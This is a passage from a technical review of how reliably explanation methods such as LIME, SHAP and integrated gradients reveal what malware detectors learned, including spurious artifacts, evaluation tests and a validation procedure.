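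The team used five malware collections and 10,000 benign apps from Google Play, and described each app by 295 permissions, intents and API calls. Their main detectors were random forests, each combining the votes of about a hundred decision trees.

They first measured how well the five methods agreed on the same app, using the overlap

$$\text{sim} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features that two methods selected. The average was below 0.3. Some of this is an effect of the formula. LORE's rules contained only about three features on average in the detection task, so their overlap with a list of 20 can't exceed 0.26 even if all three are on the list. But agreement was also below 0.3 for lists of five, where it could have been much higher. In one example, the permission to read text messages counted towards "malicious" in LIME's explanation and against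 it in SHAP's.

Then they tested the methods in three ways:

| Test | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Compared explanations of the same app from forests of 98 to 101 trees | LIME and SHAP about 0.85, LEMNA below 0.4 |
| Robustness | Subtracted the overlap between malware families from the overlap within a family | LIME 0.611, SHAP 0.354, Anchor 0.271, LORE 0.154, LEMNA 0.144 |
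| Effectiveness | Changed the selected features and checked whether the verdict changed | LIME best, LEMNA worst |

The stability score of 0.85 is surprisingly high next to the roughly one third that Warnecke and colleagues found. Fan and colleagues compared explanations across slightly different detectors, so differences between the forests, as well as random sampling, should have lowered their scores. The number of features can't fully explain the gap, because LIME's overlap was only 0.454 on the PDF network, which has 135 features. The type of detector may matter. When Fan and colleagues repeated the test on other classifiers, LIME and SHAP were much more stable on a support vector machine, a simpler kind of model, than on a neural network. The 0.85 score therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for neural detectors.

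The robustness test checks whether apps from the same malware family get similar explanations and apps from different families get different ones. Within a family, LIME's top-five lists had an average overlap of 0.840, so typically four of the five features were the same. This consistency is sensible, but apps in one family often share a lot of code, so their feature vectors may already have been nearly identical.

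In the effectiveness test, altering LIME's top five features changed the verdict for 71% of the malicious apps in the oldest collection. Altering longer lists of top features changed nearly all verdicts. LIME therefore found features that these forests depend on.

Fan and colleagues also compared the features LIME selected with human analysts' descriptions of three malware families, and found that they matched. For example, apps in the fakeinst family pose as installers and send paid texts, and LIME selected the permissions to send texts and install packages. Apps in the svpeng family lock the phone by drawing over the screen, and LIME selected the permission that allows this.

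This is encouraging, but a system had extracted the 295 features from scientific papers on Android malware, so almost any selection of them will look like malware behaviour. Matches specific to one family, such as the screen permission, are better evidence than the text-message permissions, which LIME selected for many families.

The data raise another doubt, because Liu and colleagues list this study among those that paired older malware (2010 to 2017) with newer benign apps (2019 and 2020). LIME ranked getDeviceId among the five most important features in all five detection datasets. This is the call that switched between indicating malware and indicating benign apps when Liu and colleagues reversed the age gap. LIME may have correctly reported that the forests used this call, but they may have used it partly because it revealed an app's age. High scores for stability and effectiveness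 can't rule this out. The family comparison is less exposed to this problem to the extent that it relies on telling malware families apart, because that task involves no benign apps.

### Two features that always occur together

Reliability also depends on the data. Suppose that in a collection of Windows programs, every packed file has high entropy and no other file does. Write $P = 1$ for packed and $E = 1$ for high entropy, and compare two detectors:

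| Packed ($P$) | High entropy ($E$) | Such files occur | Detector A: $0.1 + 0.8E$ | Detector B: $0.1 + 0.4E + 0.4P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| yes | no | never | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| no | yes | never | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The detectors agree on every real file, so no test set from this collection can distinguish them, but LIME can. Both detectors are linear, so LIME recovers their weights exactly with any kernel. For a packed file, LIME assigns 0.8 to entropy and 0 to packing in detector A, and 0.4 to each in detector B.

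LIME gets this information entirely from the last two rows. It switches one feature off, leaves the other on, and records the detector's score for a file that never occurs. The result describes the formula correctly, but an analyst who reads "packing: 0" would conclude that detector A ignores packing, even though it flags every packed file in the collection and no others.

Both detectors' formulas fit the training data equally well. A third formula, $0.1 + 1.2E - 0.4P$, also gives scores of 0.1 and 0.9 on the real files, but LIME would report that packing counts *against* its verdict of "malicious". Which formula a detector learns may depend on its random starting weights.

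White-box methods have the same problem. Integrated gradients would give the same numbers as LIME for all three detectors. Its path runs only through points where $E$ and $P$ are equal, but the gradient at each point measures the effect of changing one of them alone.

Whether the imaginary files matter depends on the purpose of the explanation. An attacker might be able to build a packed file with low entropy, so it is useful to know that detector A would miss it and detector B would score it 0.5. If the purpose is to find out what a detector learned from its data, the data support only the conclusion that packing and entropy together account for 0.8.

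Mohseni and colleagues probably showed this happening with real detectors when they added exact copies of 20 existing features to EMBER data. With LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, the total attribution of the original features fell by about half, from 4.08 to 2.06. With XGBoost, a similar method, the result was erratic, with some groups of features losing more than 80% of their attribution and others gaining.

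The study describes the detectors as fixed and attributes the shift to SHAP. But its explanation of the XGBoost result, that the learner breaks ties between identical features when it builds its trees, implies that the detectors were retrained with the copies included. If so, the new detectors used the copies, as detector B does, and SHAP's explanations correctly reflected that. Either way, two detectors with the same accuracy can get very different explanations, which remains a practical problem.

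### What removal tests miss

Removal tests have the same weakness as the explanations they are meant to check. To test LIME's explanation of detector A, a researcher would set $E$ to zero in a packed file and see the score fall from 0.9 to 0.1, so the explanation would pass. But LIME used the same impossible file, so the test can't show whether the detector's score on that file is a sensible basis for an explanation. Tests that set features to zero may also favour methods that treat zero as "absent", such as integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline.

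A score can also fall simply because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. In an example from He and colleagues, using the network for source code, deleting the 20% of words that the plain gradient ranked highest lowered the score by 72%. Deleting the top 20% according to integrated gradients lowered it by the same amount, although the two selections were very different. Deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%, so random selection would be the best explanation by the usual standard.

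This is one piece of code, but He and colleagues report that random selection often beats the explanation methods on complex data. They propose tests that avoid damaging the input. In one, they gradually train a network to respond to a planted pattern, saving copies of the network along the way. As the network comes to rely on the pattern, a good explanation should highlight more of it. For one image network, the correlation between reliance and highlighting was 0.979 for the plain gradient and 0.607 for LIME. Integrated gradients did well on these tests even with complex data, where every method had scored badly on the older tests. But a planted pattern is probably easier to highlight than a clue spread over a whole file.

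Another reply is to remove the features and retrain the model, so that the altered inputs are no longer unusual to it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls this method, ROAR (remove and retrain), one of the more defensible tests but notes that every measurement requires a full round of training.

Retraining has its own problem with correlated features. If a researcher removes entropy from the data and retrains detector A, the new detector uses packing instead and scores as well as before. The researcher would conclude that entropy hadn't mattered, though it was the only feature in the original formula. The test measures whether other features carry the same information, which is useful to know about a dataset but reveals little about a particular detector. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of such measures, notes that retraining tests rate a method on average and can't judge the explanation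 of a single file. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) adds that ROAR's results sometimes contradict what theory predicts.

### Making explanations more reliable

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or LRP for anyone with access to the network, and LIME, possibly run several times, for anyone without it. This is sound advice for a company examining its own neural detector, since it removes random variation with little effort. It doesn't help with detectors made of decision trees, which have no useful gradients, and it doesn't settle which baseline to use.

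Averaging several runs of LIME also reduces random variation, but averaging ten runs with 500 copies each reduces it only about as much as a single run with 5,000. Averaging can't correct an error common to every run. For instance, LIME's text version gave the unused INTERNET feature in the toy detector a negative weight, which remains no matter how many copies LIME draws.

A better surrogate doesn't solve the problem of unrealistic files either. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) presents HF-LIME, which replaces LIME's linear model and imitates classifiers more closely on small medical and wine datasets. But LIME's linear model already fits detectors A and B perfectly.

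Realistic perturbations address that problem. A researcher could change $E$ and $P$ only together, for instance by comparing the packed program with its unpacked original. The explanation would then give 0.8 to the pair as a whole. This is less detailed than LIME's explanation, but it describes only files that exist. Building realistic variants takes much more work than setting numbers to zero, and it requires knowing which features belong together.

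None of these remedies makes explanations safe from deliberate manipulation, which is possible with white-box methods as well as with LIME and SHAP.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly confirm that sampling-based explanations are unstable. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, ran each method with two random seeds and compared the ten most important features:

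| Data | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA | Integrated gradients | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware, 135 features | 0.116 | 0.170 | 0.381 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Windows malware families, 100 features | 0.192 | 0.229 | not applicable | 1 | 0.10 |

The last column shows the overlap between two random selections of ten features. LIME's lists for PDF files overlapped barely more than that, and far less than the 0.454 that Warnecke and colleagues measured on PDF files with 135 features, so stability depends a lot on the network and the settings. On web pages and network traffic, LIME's runs shared 42% to 56% of their top features.

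Shreekumar and colleagues propose a detector, XSEC, that produces its own explanations instead of relying on a separate method. XSEC learns a set of masks that each select a few features. A neural network converts the selected features into a list of numbers and compares it with a learned prototype, a typical pattern for one class. The verdict depends only on these similarities. To explain it, XSEC adds up the masks that matched best, weighted by similarity. The explanation therefore comes from the same calculation as the verdict and is always the same for a given file.

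Shreekumar and colleagues describe the loss in performance as minimal, but on PDF malware the false positive rate rose from 0.10% for an ordinary network to 0.70%, and accuracy fell from 99.85% to 98.95%. An office scanning 10,000 harmless documents would get 70 false alarms instead of 10. The explanations are also less transparent than they seem, because a neural network still processes the features within each mask, and features in the same mask always get equal credit. Retraining XSEC could produce different masks, so its perfect stability holds only for one trained copy.

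Moving from local to global explanations doesn't remove the problem of instability. Mohammed and Zhang gave the instability of LIME and SHAP as a reason to use TRUSTEE, a global method, instead. But TRUSTEE also draws random samples, and its trees for EMBER changed completely between runs.

Outside security, *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) compared LIME and SHAP with DeepLIFT, a white-box method similar to LRP, on the same neural network. On a common census dataset, DeepLIFT scored 85 for robustness, LIME 18 and SHAP 14. Scores below 50 count as highly unstable. The paper's remedy is to combine explanations from several models.

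How well LIME fits the model isn't a reliable warning of unstable explanations either. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how much of the variation in a model's scores LIME's linear model could reproduce near each input. The median was 0.545, and a fifth of the explanations were below 0.5. When the researchers grouped people's ages into a few ranges, the weight of age changed by more than random variation could explain, but the fit hardly changed. Kernel SHAP reproduced every prediction almost perfectly, but its formula guarantees this, so its fit can't show whether its explanations are stable.

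Formal methods offer a stricter comparison by proving that a small set of features guarantees a verdict, whatever values the others take. On network-intrusion data, *Extending XReason* (2025) found average rank correlations with such proofs of 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. These low correlations don't mean that LIME and SHAP were mostly wrong, because a full ranking can't perfectly match proofs that only sort features into needed and not needed. A feature can also have a large effect on the score without belonging to the smallest set that guarantees the verdict.

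Language models now write explanations of malware in plain English. *AsmRAG* (2026) describes a detector that retrieves similar machine code and has a language model explain the match. A second language model checked 2,148 claims from these explanations against the code and found 91.1% fully supported. This result is useful to an analyst who wants to know what a program does. But a claim can be true of the program without having influenced the verdict, so the result does not show whether a separate neural detector relied on the same behaviour.

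*MARS* (2026) partly closes this gap by using a fixed rule to calculate the malware score from the category and severity of the language model's claims, so anyone can repeat the calculation. But we still don't know why the language model made those claims, and it may make different ones the next time.

This work has not produced an agreed test of fidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with consumer credit, argues that existing tests conflict because they leave different choices open: what an explanation is meant to describe about the model, which comparisons count as evidence, and how to combine them. The packing example fits this account. The explanation "entropy 0.8, packing 0" is right if it is meant to describe detector A's formula, because files with only one of the two features are then fair evidence. It is misleading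 if it is meant to describe how the detector sorts the programs people actually have, because those files are then irrelevant.

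## Can an explanation reveal an artifact that nobody suspects?

An explanation can reveal an artifact that nobody suspected. At Sophos, LIME ranked the hash-based file names from customers' tests highest among suspicious tokens. But a good explanation method alone doesn't show that a detector has learned what malware is like. People often conclude that it has after reading a few explanations and seeing that the highlighted features look sensible.

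### Four premises

To get from "the explanation looks sensible" to "the detector learned the concept", all of these have to be true:

1. The attribution is faithful, so the highlighted features are the ones the detector used.
2. The examined files are representative of the files the detector will judge.
3. The reader would recognise an artifact in the explanation.
4. The detector uses a sensible feature for a sensible reason.

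An unfaithful attribution can hide an artifact behind a reasonable feature. He and colleagues explained an image network that recognised airplanes by the blue sky. A variant of integrated gradients highlighted only the sky, but ordinary integrated gradients also highlighted the airplane. Anyone who saw only the second heatmap could easily have believed that the network recognised the airplane itself.

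The choice of files to explain matters because, as *ExSum* (2022) argues, people invariably draw general conclusions from local explanations. If an explanation highlights a hospital's watermark on one chest X-ray, they expect the network to use the watermark wherever there is one. They presumably generalise from reassuring explanations too, so a small sample can mislead them. If an artifact determines 2% of a detector's verdicts, 20 randomly chosen explanations will miss it about two times in three.

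*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes a security team in which other tools had already dealt with the malware that was easy to detect. The analysts got the difficult files rather than a random sample, so they would rarely have seen an explanation of an easy verdict, where a classifier may rely on a shortcut most often.

Even a faithful explanation of the right file may mean nothing to the reader. For example, the letters QQSV are a trace of a compiler, but this isn't apparent until someone disassembles them.

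The last premise is the hardest to check, because the getDeviceId call can get the same attribution whether an Android detector uses it as a sign of spyware or of an old app. Liu and colleagues had to change the dataset to tell that age was involved.

### Planted artifacts in pictures

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds, so the results concern images only. They added an artifact, either a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background, to the training images of one class. For instance, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto hand X-rays of children before puberty.

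To confirm that a network relied on the artifact, the researchers added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as defective if more than 85% of these pictures moved to the artifact's class, and as clean if fewer than 10% did so for each artifact tested.

They then compared heatmaps with a measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. The results for integrated gradients on the hand X-rays were:

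| Comparison | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| A defective network's heatmap and the artifact's true location | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Heatmaps of a defective and a clean network, for pictures with the artifact | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Heatmaps of a defective and a clean network, for pictures without the artifact | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The heatmaps located the tag but not the blur. They also produced false alarms, since integrated gradients highlighted the tag to some extent even in clean networks, with a similarity of 0.46 to its true location. A highlighted tag therefore doesn't prove that the network uses it.

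The last row simulates an unknown artifact, because the reader sees only pictures that don't contain it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to reveal the tag in this case, but their numbers are less clear. By their definition, a high similarity would mean that the defect leaves no trace in the heatmaps, and 0.35 is low, so the heatmaps of the two networks did differ. But two clean networks with different starting weights might also produce different heatmaps, and a developer who has only one network can't make the comparison anyway.

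The team also tested concept activation, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept chosen by the user. To test for hospital tags, the user collects pictures that have them and fits a linear classifier that separates the network's internal responses to these pictures from its responses to others. The classifier defines a direction, and the method measures how the class score changes when the internal responses are shifted in that direction. The method detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, but was less successful with the blur. When the team tested only for medical concepts such as the wrist, the results for defective and clean networks didn't differ significantly.

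An automatic search for concepts didn't solve this problem. One such method cuts pictures into segments and treats each as a possible concept, but it gave the tag its own segment in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### What 200 people noticed

In the second half of the study, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told some participants about possible artifacts and told the others nothing. The median ratings were:

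| Explanation | Clean, no hint | Clean, with hint | Defective, no hint | Defective, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only concept activation led people to reject the defective classifier, and only when they had a hint. Still, "ineffective" is slightly too strong for the heatmaps and concept activation. Without a hint, both lowered the median rating of the defective classifier from 4 to 3 and left the clean classifier's at 4. People became more doubtful, but a rating of 3 probably wouldn't keep a bad classifier out of use.

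*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations after all. It also compared explanations of models that do and don't rely on an artifact. This is a fair way to rank methods, but it measures whether the explanations contain information about the artifact, not whether a person with a single model would notice it.

There is little later evidence on how people use explanations. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) found no evidence that heatmaps helped people familiar with machine learning to choose between models or predict their behaviour. Its sample was too small to detect a slight benefit, and it left spurious correlations to future work.

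These results could be too pessimistic for malware, because features like permissions and API calls have names, and the word "malware" in a file path is as conspicuous as a hospital tag. They could also be too optimistic, because many malware artifacts are more like the blur, which is spread over the picture and easy to overlook. For example, a difference in average entropy or in the mix of compilers doesn't appear in any single place.

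### Malware analysts as readers

In *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) applied eight explanation methods to one PDF malware network and showed a security expert with over ten years of experience the ten most relevant features from each. The expert would use only the lists that ranked the average position of images in the document first, such as those from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

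This is a strange result, because neither of those two lists contains a JavaScript feature. LIME's list starts with one, and JavaScript is among the better-supported signs of a malicious PDF. The expert was also interested in a feature called author_dot, which apparently counts the full stops in the author field, and had never considered it an indicator of malware. It may be a real clue or an accident of how someone collected the documents, and the ranking doesn't show which. The expert sensibly asked for examples of files in which the feature had helped.

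One expert can't represent the profession, but the episode shows how an expert who trusts the network can make the opposite mistake and accept an artifact as a discovery.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues observed eleven analysts during their normal work. The analysts had to decide whether alerts about PDF files and macros were real threats, and could open an explanation from TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees. They seldom used the explanations, which didn't improve the accuracy of their decisions. In the team's earlier study of a broader group, participants often agreed with the model regardless of the explanation. Most of the analysts also didn't maintain the models, so they would have had to report any artifact they noticed to another group.

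Practitioners are more hopeful. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 of them for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. They generally found highlighted features useful for checking whether a model is correct, although some worried that explanations could overload or mislead analysts. These are opinions, and none of the three studies planted an artifact in a malware detector to see whether analysts would find it. That experiment would be more informative than further interviews.

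### Cues that are missing from the file

Some artifacts never reach the reader because they aren't in the file. Suppose a detector's score is

$$f = 0.85 - 0.8\,Q + 0.05\,E,$$

where $Q$ is 1 if the file contains QQSV and $E$ is 1 if its entropy is high. A harmless packed program has high entropy, and packing hides its QQSV, so it scores 0.9 and sets off a false alarm. The real reason is the missing compiler pattern, because with QQSV the score would be only 0.1.

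The missing QQSV, like the missing permission in the harmless toy app, gets no weight from LIME or from integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline. Both methods give entropy a weight of 0.05. Entropy is the only feature on the list, and an analyst would probably find it a sensible reason to suspect the program.

A different baseline can reveal the missing cue. If the baseline is an unpacked harmless program with QQSV and low entropy, integrated gradients gives the absence of QQSV an attribution of $(0-1)(-0.8) = 0.8$. Coull and Gardner compared files with real programs in this way, and their network's explanations included the absence of a signature entry. But this works only if the baseline contains the cue, and someone who doesn't suspect the cue can't deliberately choose a baseline that contains it.

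In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) demonstrated the problem with pictures of sheep and cows. They put a red square in the corner of the training pictures of sheep but not in the test pictures. The network learned to use the square, so it often mistook sheep without one for cows. When they explained one of these mistakes with Grad-CAM, the heatmap mainly highlighted the sheep.

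Their solution is to look for the cue in the training data. They first measure how similarly a training picture and the test picture would change the network's weights $\theta$:

$$S = \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z^{\text{test}}),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z^{\text{train}})\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network's error on a picture $z$ with its correct label. If $S$ is high, training on one picture also reduces the error on the other. They then take the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training picture, which produces a heatmap of the parts that made it influential. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with red squares, and the heatmaps highlighted the squares.

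The ranking of training pictures reveals little here, because if every training picture of a sheep had a square, any list of influential sheep pictures would show squares. The heatmaps are more useful. In a separate check on small photographs, Bacha and George kept only the highlighted pixels of a training picture, trained for one more step and measured the error on the test picture. Keeping the top 10% to 60% of pixels reduced the error more than keeping the same number of random pixels.

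For a malware detector, this could show that a false alarm on a packed program comes from QQSV in the benign training files. It would require access to the training files and a gradient for each of them, which takes a lot of computation with millions of programs. The reader would also still have to recognise the highlighted bytes, and a repeated sequence of push instructions is much harder to spot than a red square that keeps appearing in pictures of sheep.

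### Why good explanations prove less than bad ones

Finding an artifact is therefore stronger evidence than finding none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review of explanations finds an artifact in 30% of the detectors that rely on one and raises a false alarm for 2% of those that don't. If a detector is equally likely to belong to either group, finding a clear artifact raises the probability that it relies on one from 50% to 94%, while finding nothing lowers that probability only to 42%.

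Reading more explanations helps reviewers find rare artifacts, but it does little to prevent other failures of review. For example, a reviewer who doesn't recognise a compiler pattern in the first file probably won't recognise it in later ones.

The strength of a positive finding depends on the false-alarm rate. With a rate of 15% instead of 2%, the same finding would raise the probability only to 67%. False alarms are a real concern, as shown by the hospital tags highlighted in clean networks and the PDF features that received relevance although every document had them. Seeing the same artifact in many explanations doesn't rule out a systematic error in the method. The hash names were convincing because the Sophos team also traced where they came from and measured detection without them.

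### Explanations in analysts' own terms

One reply is that much of the difficulty comes from the detector's input, and that analysts could spot any artifact if the detector used only properties they understand.

Homola, Anthony and colleagues (2025) describe such a vocabulary for Windows programs in *A Note on Methods for Explainable Malware Analysis*. It is an ontology, a formal list of categories and the relations between them, with 195 classes. Of these, 139 are actions such as writing to a file, which the team derived from the functions a program imports. Others describe suspicious properties, such as a section that is both writable and executable. The team left out EMBER's counts of byte values because nobody could make sense of them in an explanation.

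Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks*, trained a logic explained network on yes/no features of this kind from EMBER. This type of neural network learns to rely on few inputs and produces a rule that explains its predictions. The rule for a single file joins the relevant properties with "and", as in "has a high-entropy section and has no signature". The rule for the whole class joins many of these single-file rules with "or". Unlike LIME's explanations, these rules can include properties that the file lacks.

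| Network | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logic explained network, 10 features | 80.1% | 24.5% |
| Logic explained network, 1,000 features | 92.3% | 6.5% |
| Logic explained network, all features | 87.0% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary neural network from another study | 95% | 4.8% |

Anthony and colleagues call this competitive with black-box models, but that overstates the result. Their best network caught 91.2% of the malware at a false positive rate of 6.5%, while Anderson and Roth's original EMBER model caught 98.2% at a rate of 1%. On 10,000 harmless files, those rates would produce about 650 false alarms for the network and 100 for the EMBER model.

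Shorter rules also match the network less closely. In a workshop version of the study, *Logically Explainable Malware Detection* (2024), the complete rule for a network with 25 features matched 93% of the network's verdicts but had 42,175 terms, too many for anyone to read. The better of two shortening methods produced a rule that matched 84%, so a reader who checks that rule for artifacts is checking something that disagrees with the network on about one file in six.

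Other methods learn readable rules without a neural network. One that searches for definitions in the ontology's language reached an F1 score of only 74%, with a false positive rate of 22%. Such searches are so slow that the team used just 1,000 files. Separate definitions for five malware families did much better, with an F1 score of 91% and a false positive rate of 0.24%.

### Who chooses the concepts?

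Anthony and colleagues showed four of their network's rules to a security expert, who found all of them meaningful. One rule classifies a file as malicious if it has a high-entropy section, isn't a library and contains no debugging information. The expert recognised this as packed malware. But plenty of legitimate software is packed too, and whether a program contains debugging information depends on how its developer built it. When Homola and colleagues applied SHAP to an ordinary network with the same vocabulary, the three most important features were debugging information, being a library and high entropy. These terms are all readable, but they describe how programs are built and packaged more than what they do.

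Some rules from a decision tree are more obviously suspect. One branch counts a writable section named "didat" towards "benign", and another counts a readable section named "coderpub" towards "malware". Microsoft's tools typically create .didat for libraries that a program loads late. The ontology records section names, so a model can use them to recognise build tools.

Another rule classifies a program as malicious, with a confidence of 0.986, if it can create a window, imports very few functions and contains few web addresses. Malware experts found rules with terms like "very few imports" useful. But packing hides imports, so the rule may largely detect packing. For the same reason, "performs few actions" may only mean that the program's actions aren't visible.

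Naming the concepts in advance reduces the problem. A network that never receives raw bytes can't learn QQSV from them, and an expert can read through 195 classes and remove doubtful ones. But most of the problem then lies in the choice of concepts, and concepts that make sense individually can still form an artifact together. All the permissions and API calls that the Android detector XMal used had documented meanings, yet XMal still learned to tell old apps from new ones.

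## How should explanations be used to validate a detector?

Attributions can bring up features that nobody thought to test, but they can't settle whether a detector would do worse without them. For that, someone has to change the files or the training data and measure the result. Attributions should therefore propose what to test, and interventions should decide. In practice, the procedure could look like this:

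1. Explain many files, including errors and borderline cases.
2. Group top features that come from the same source in the file.
3. Count how often each group occurs in each class and each data source.
4. Trace the suspicious ones to their origin.
5. Remove or balance each suspected feature, retrain the detector and compare.
6. Test the new detector on later files and on files from other sources.

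### Which files to explain

A random sample shows how common a clue is. If a clue determines a share $p$ of the verdicts, a sample of $n$ files misses it with probability $(1-p)^n$. If the clue determines 2% of verdicts, the sample needs about 150 files to bring that probability below 5%. This is a minimum, because it assumes the reader recognises the clue the first time it appears.

Errors and borderline files should each have their own sample. A false alarm may be a harmless file that happens to contain an artifact of the malicious class, and a weak clue can change how a borderline file is classified. These samples should stay separate from the random one, because combining them would make the clues behind errors look more common than they are.

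It also helps to explain each file more than once, using several random seeds for LIME and a second baseline for integrated gradients. The second baseline could be a typical program from the other class, so that the attributions can also include features the file lacks.

### From features to suspects

Guo and colleagues recommend grouping similar explanations before reading them, and in their own study they grouped identical ones. Grouping only identical explanations isn't enough for byte patterns. When 40% of the benign files were packed, Mohammed and Zhang found four different top-ranked byte sequences across five runs. Two of the sequences overlap by five bytes, and all four come from digital certificates. The explanation would look unstable in the raw lists, but grouping the sequences by source would show that one from a certificate ranked first in every run.

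Automatic grouping is less dependable. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) clustered heatmaps of image classifiers to find pictures that shared a shortcut. Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups, so they had to draw the clusters by hand. On one set of tissue images, the clusters reflected a black bar at the edge of some pictures instead of the colour difference they were looking for.

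Counting by class alone can mislead, as this invented example shows:

| Source | Malicious files with the feature | Benign files with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Security vendor | 720 of 900 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Software archive | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Both together | 730 of 1,000 (73%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) |

The totals make the feature look like a strong sign of malware, but within each source it does not help distinguish malicious files from benign ones. If every malicious file came from one source and every benign file from the other, counting could not reveal that the feature only reflects the source, and the only remedy would be to collect more files.

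Counting can also start without a detector. *Bias in the Shadows* ranks the fields of network traffic by adjusted mutual information, which measures how much a field reveals about the label, corrected for chance:

$$\text{AMI}(X,Y) = \frac{I(X;Y) - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X), H(Y)\} - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}.$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between field $X$ and label $Y$, $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is its expected value if the labels were shuffled, and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about $X$ or $Y$. A person then sorts the top fields by where they come from. This could catch clues that an attribution method misses, but it tests one field at a time, so it can miss fields that are informative only in combination.

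The study also compared traffic from the same apps on a fast, stable network and on a slow, unreliable one. The TCP window size, which is how much data a machine is ready to receive, was distributed very differently on the two networks (a divergence of 2.36, against 0.06 for packet length). Because window size changes this much with the connection, it is a poor basis for recognising an app.

Tracing a suspect feature usually means opening the files, which is how Mohammed and Zhang recognised the certificates. Some suspect features can be identified without attribution. Their dataset had columns named malicious_vt and benign_vt, apparently counts of VirusTotal verdicts, which they deleted before training.

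### Testing a suspicion

The easiest test is to change the feature in existing files, for example by renaming them or stripping their certificates, and then score them again. This shows whether the current detector responds to the feature. Retraining shows what a detector can learn from the data when the feature no longer separates the classes.

A detector retrained after removing files from its training set should be compared with several detectors trained after removing the same number of files at random. This controls for the smaller training set and for the slight differences between training runs on the same data. All the detectors should be tested on the same files, including some where the suspected feature appears in the class it is not usually associated with.

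Mohammed and Zhang changed the share of packed files and retrained their models, which is more than most attribution studies do. But they report accuracy only as above 90% (above 95% for their second type of model), so readers can see how the top features changed but not how the error rates did.

The final test should use files that had no role in finding the artifact, ideally newer files and files from another source. Explaining the new detector's verdicts is also useful, because it may have learned another artifact in place of the old one.

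### A worked example

Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Attributions point to a suspected artifact, and it turns out that 40% of the malicious test files carry it and that the detector catches every one of them. Its detection rate on the rest is

$$\frac{0.90 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} = \frac{0.50}{0.60} \approx 83\%.$$

In a test set with 1,000 malicious files, the detector catches 900, of which 400 carry the artifact. It therefore catches 500 of the other 600 files. With only 600 files, sampling error alone makes that rate uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

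The 83% detection rate was measured at the old threshold, which may no longer give a false positive rate of 0.1%. Suppose the test set has 10,000 benign files and 10 false alarms, and that 200 of the benign files carry the artifact and cause 8 of the alarms. Removing those 200 leaves 9,800 benign files and 2 false alarms, a rate of 0.02%. Lowering the threshold until there are 9 false alarms would keep the rate below 0.1% and probably catch more than 83% of the remaining malware, so comparing 83% with the original 90% exaggerates how much the artifact contributed to detection.

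The error can also go the other way. If the cleaning rule removes 5,000 benign files that never caused an alarm, the same 10 alarms among the remaining 5,000 raise the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. The threshold then has to rise to restore the original rate, and detection may fall below 83%. Resetting the threshold on the test files will make the result look slightly too good, so it should be done on cleaned validation files.

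The 83% also doesn't measure how well the detector would do on the 400 other malicious files if the artifact were removed. Those files may be easy to recognise without it. At the old threshold, the detector could catch anywhere from none to all of them, which would put its overall detection rate between 50% and 90%. Removing the artifact from those files and rescoring them would give the actual figure.

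None of these numbers can predict how well a detector retrained without the artifact would perform. The artifact was enough to classify many malicious files correctly during training, so training did little to make the network learn anything else from them. Without the artifact, it might learn better clues and beat 83% on the other files. It might also do worse if cleaning removed much of the training data or if those files contain no other clue.

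### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the test set | Gives a more honest score | The detector still relies on the artifact |
| Clean the training set | Removes the files that taught the artifact | Loses data, and the detector never learns that the artifact is irrelevant |
| Drop the feature | Makes it invisible to the detector | Other features may carry the same information |
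| Rebalance | Makes the artifact equally common in both classes | Needs enough counterexamples |
| Add altered training files | Creates counterexamples | The alterations may be unrealistic |

Kyadige and colleagues chose the first remedy at Sophos when they pruned customers' tests from the test data.

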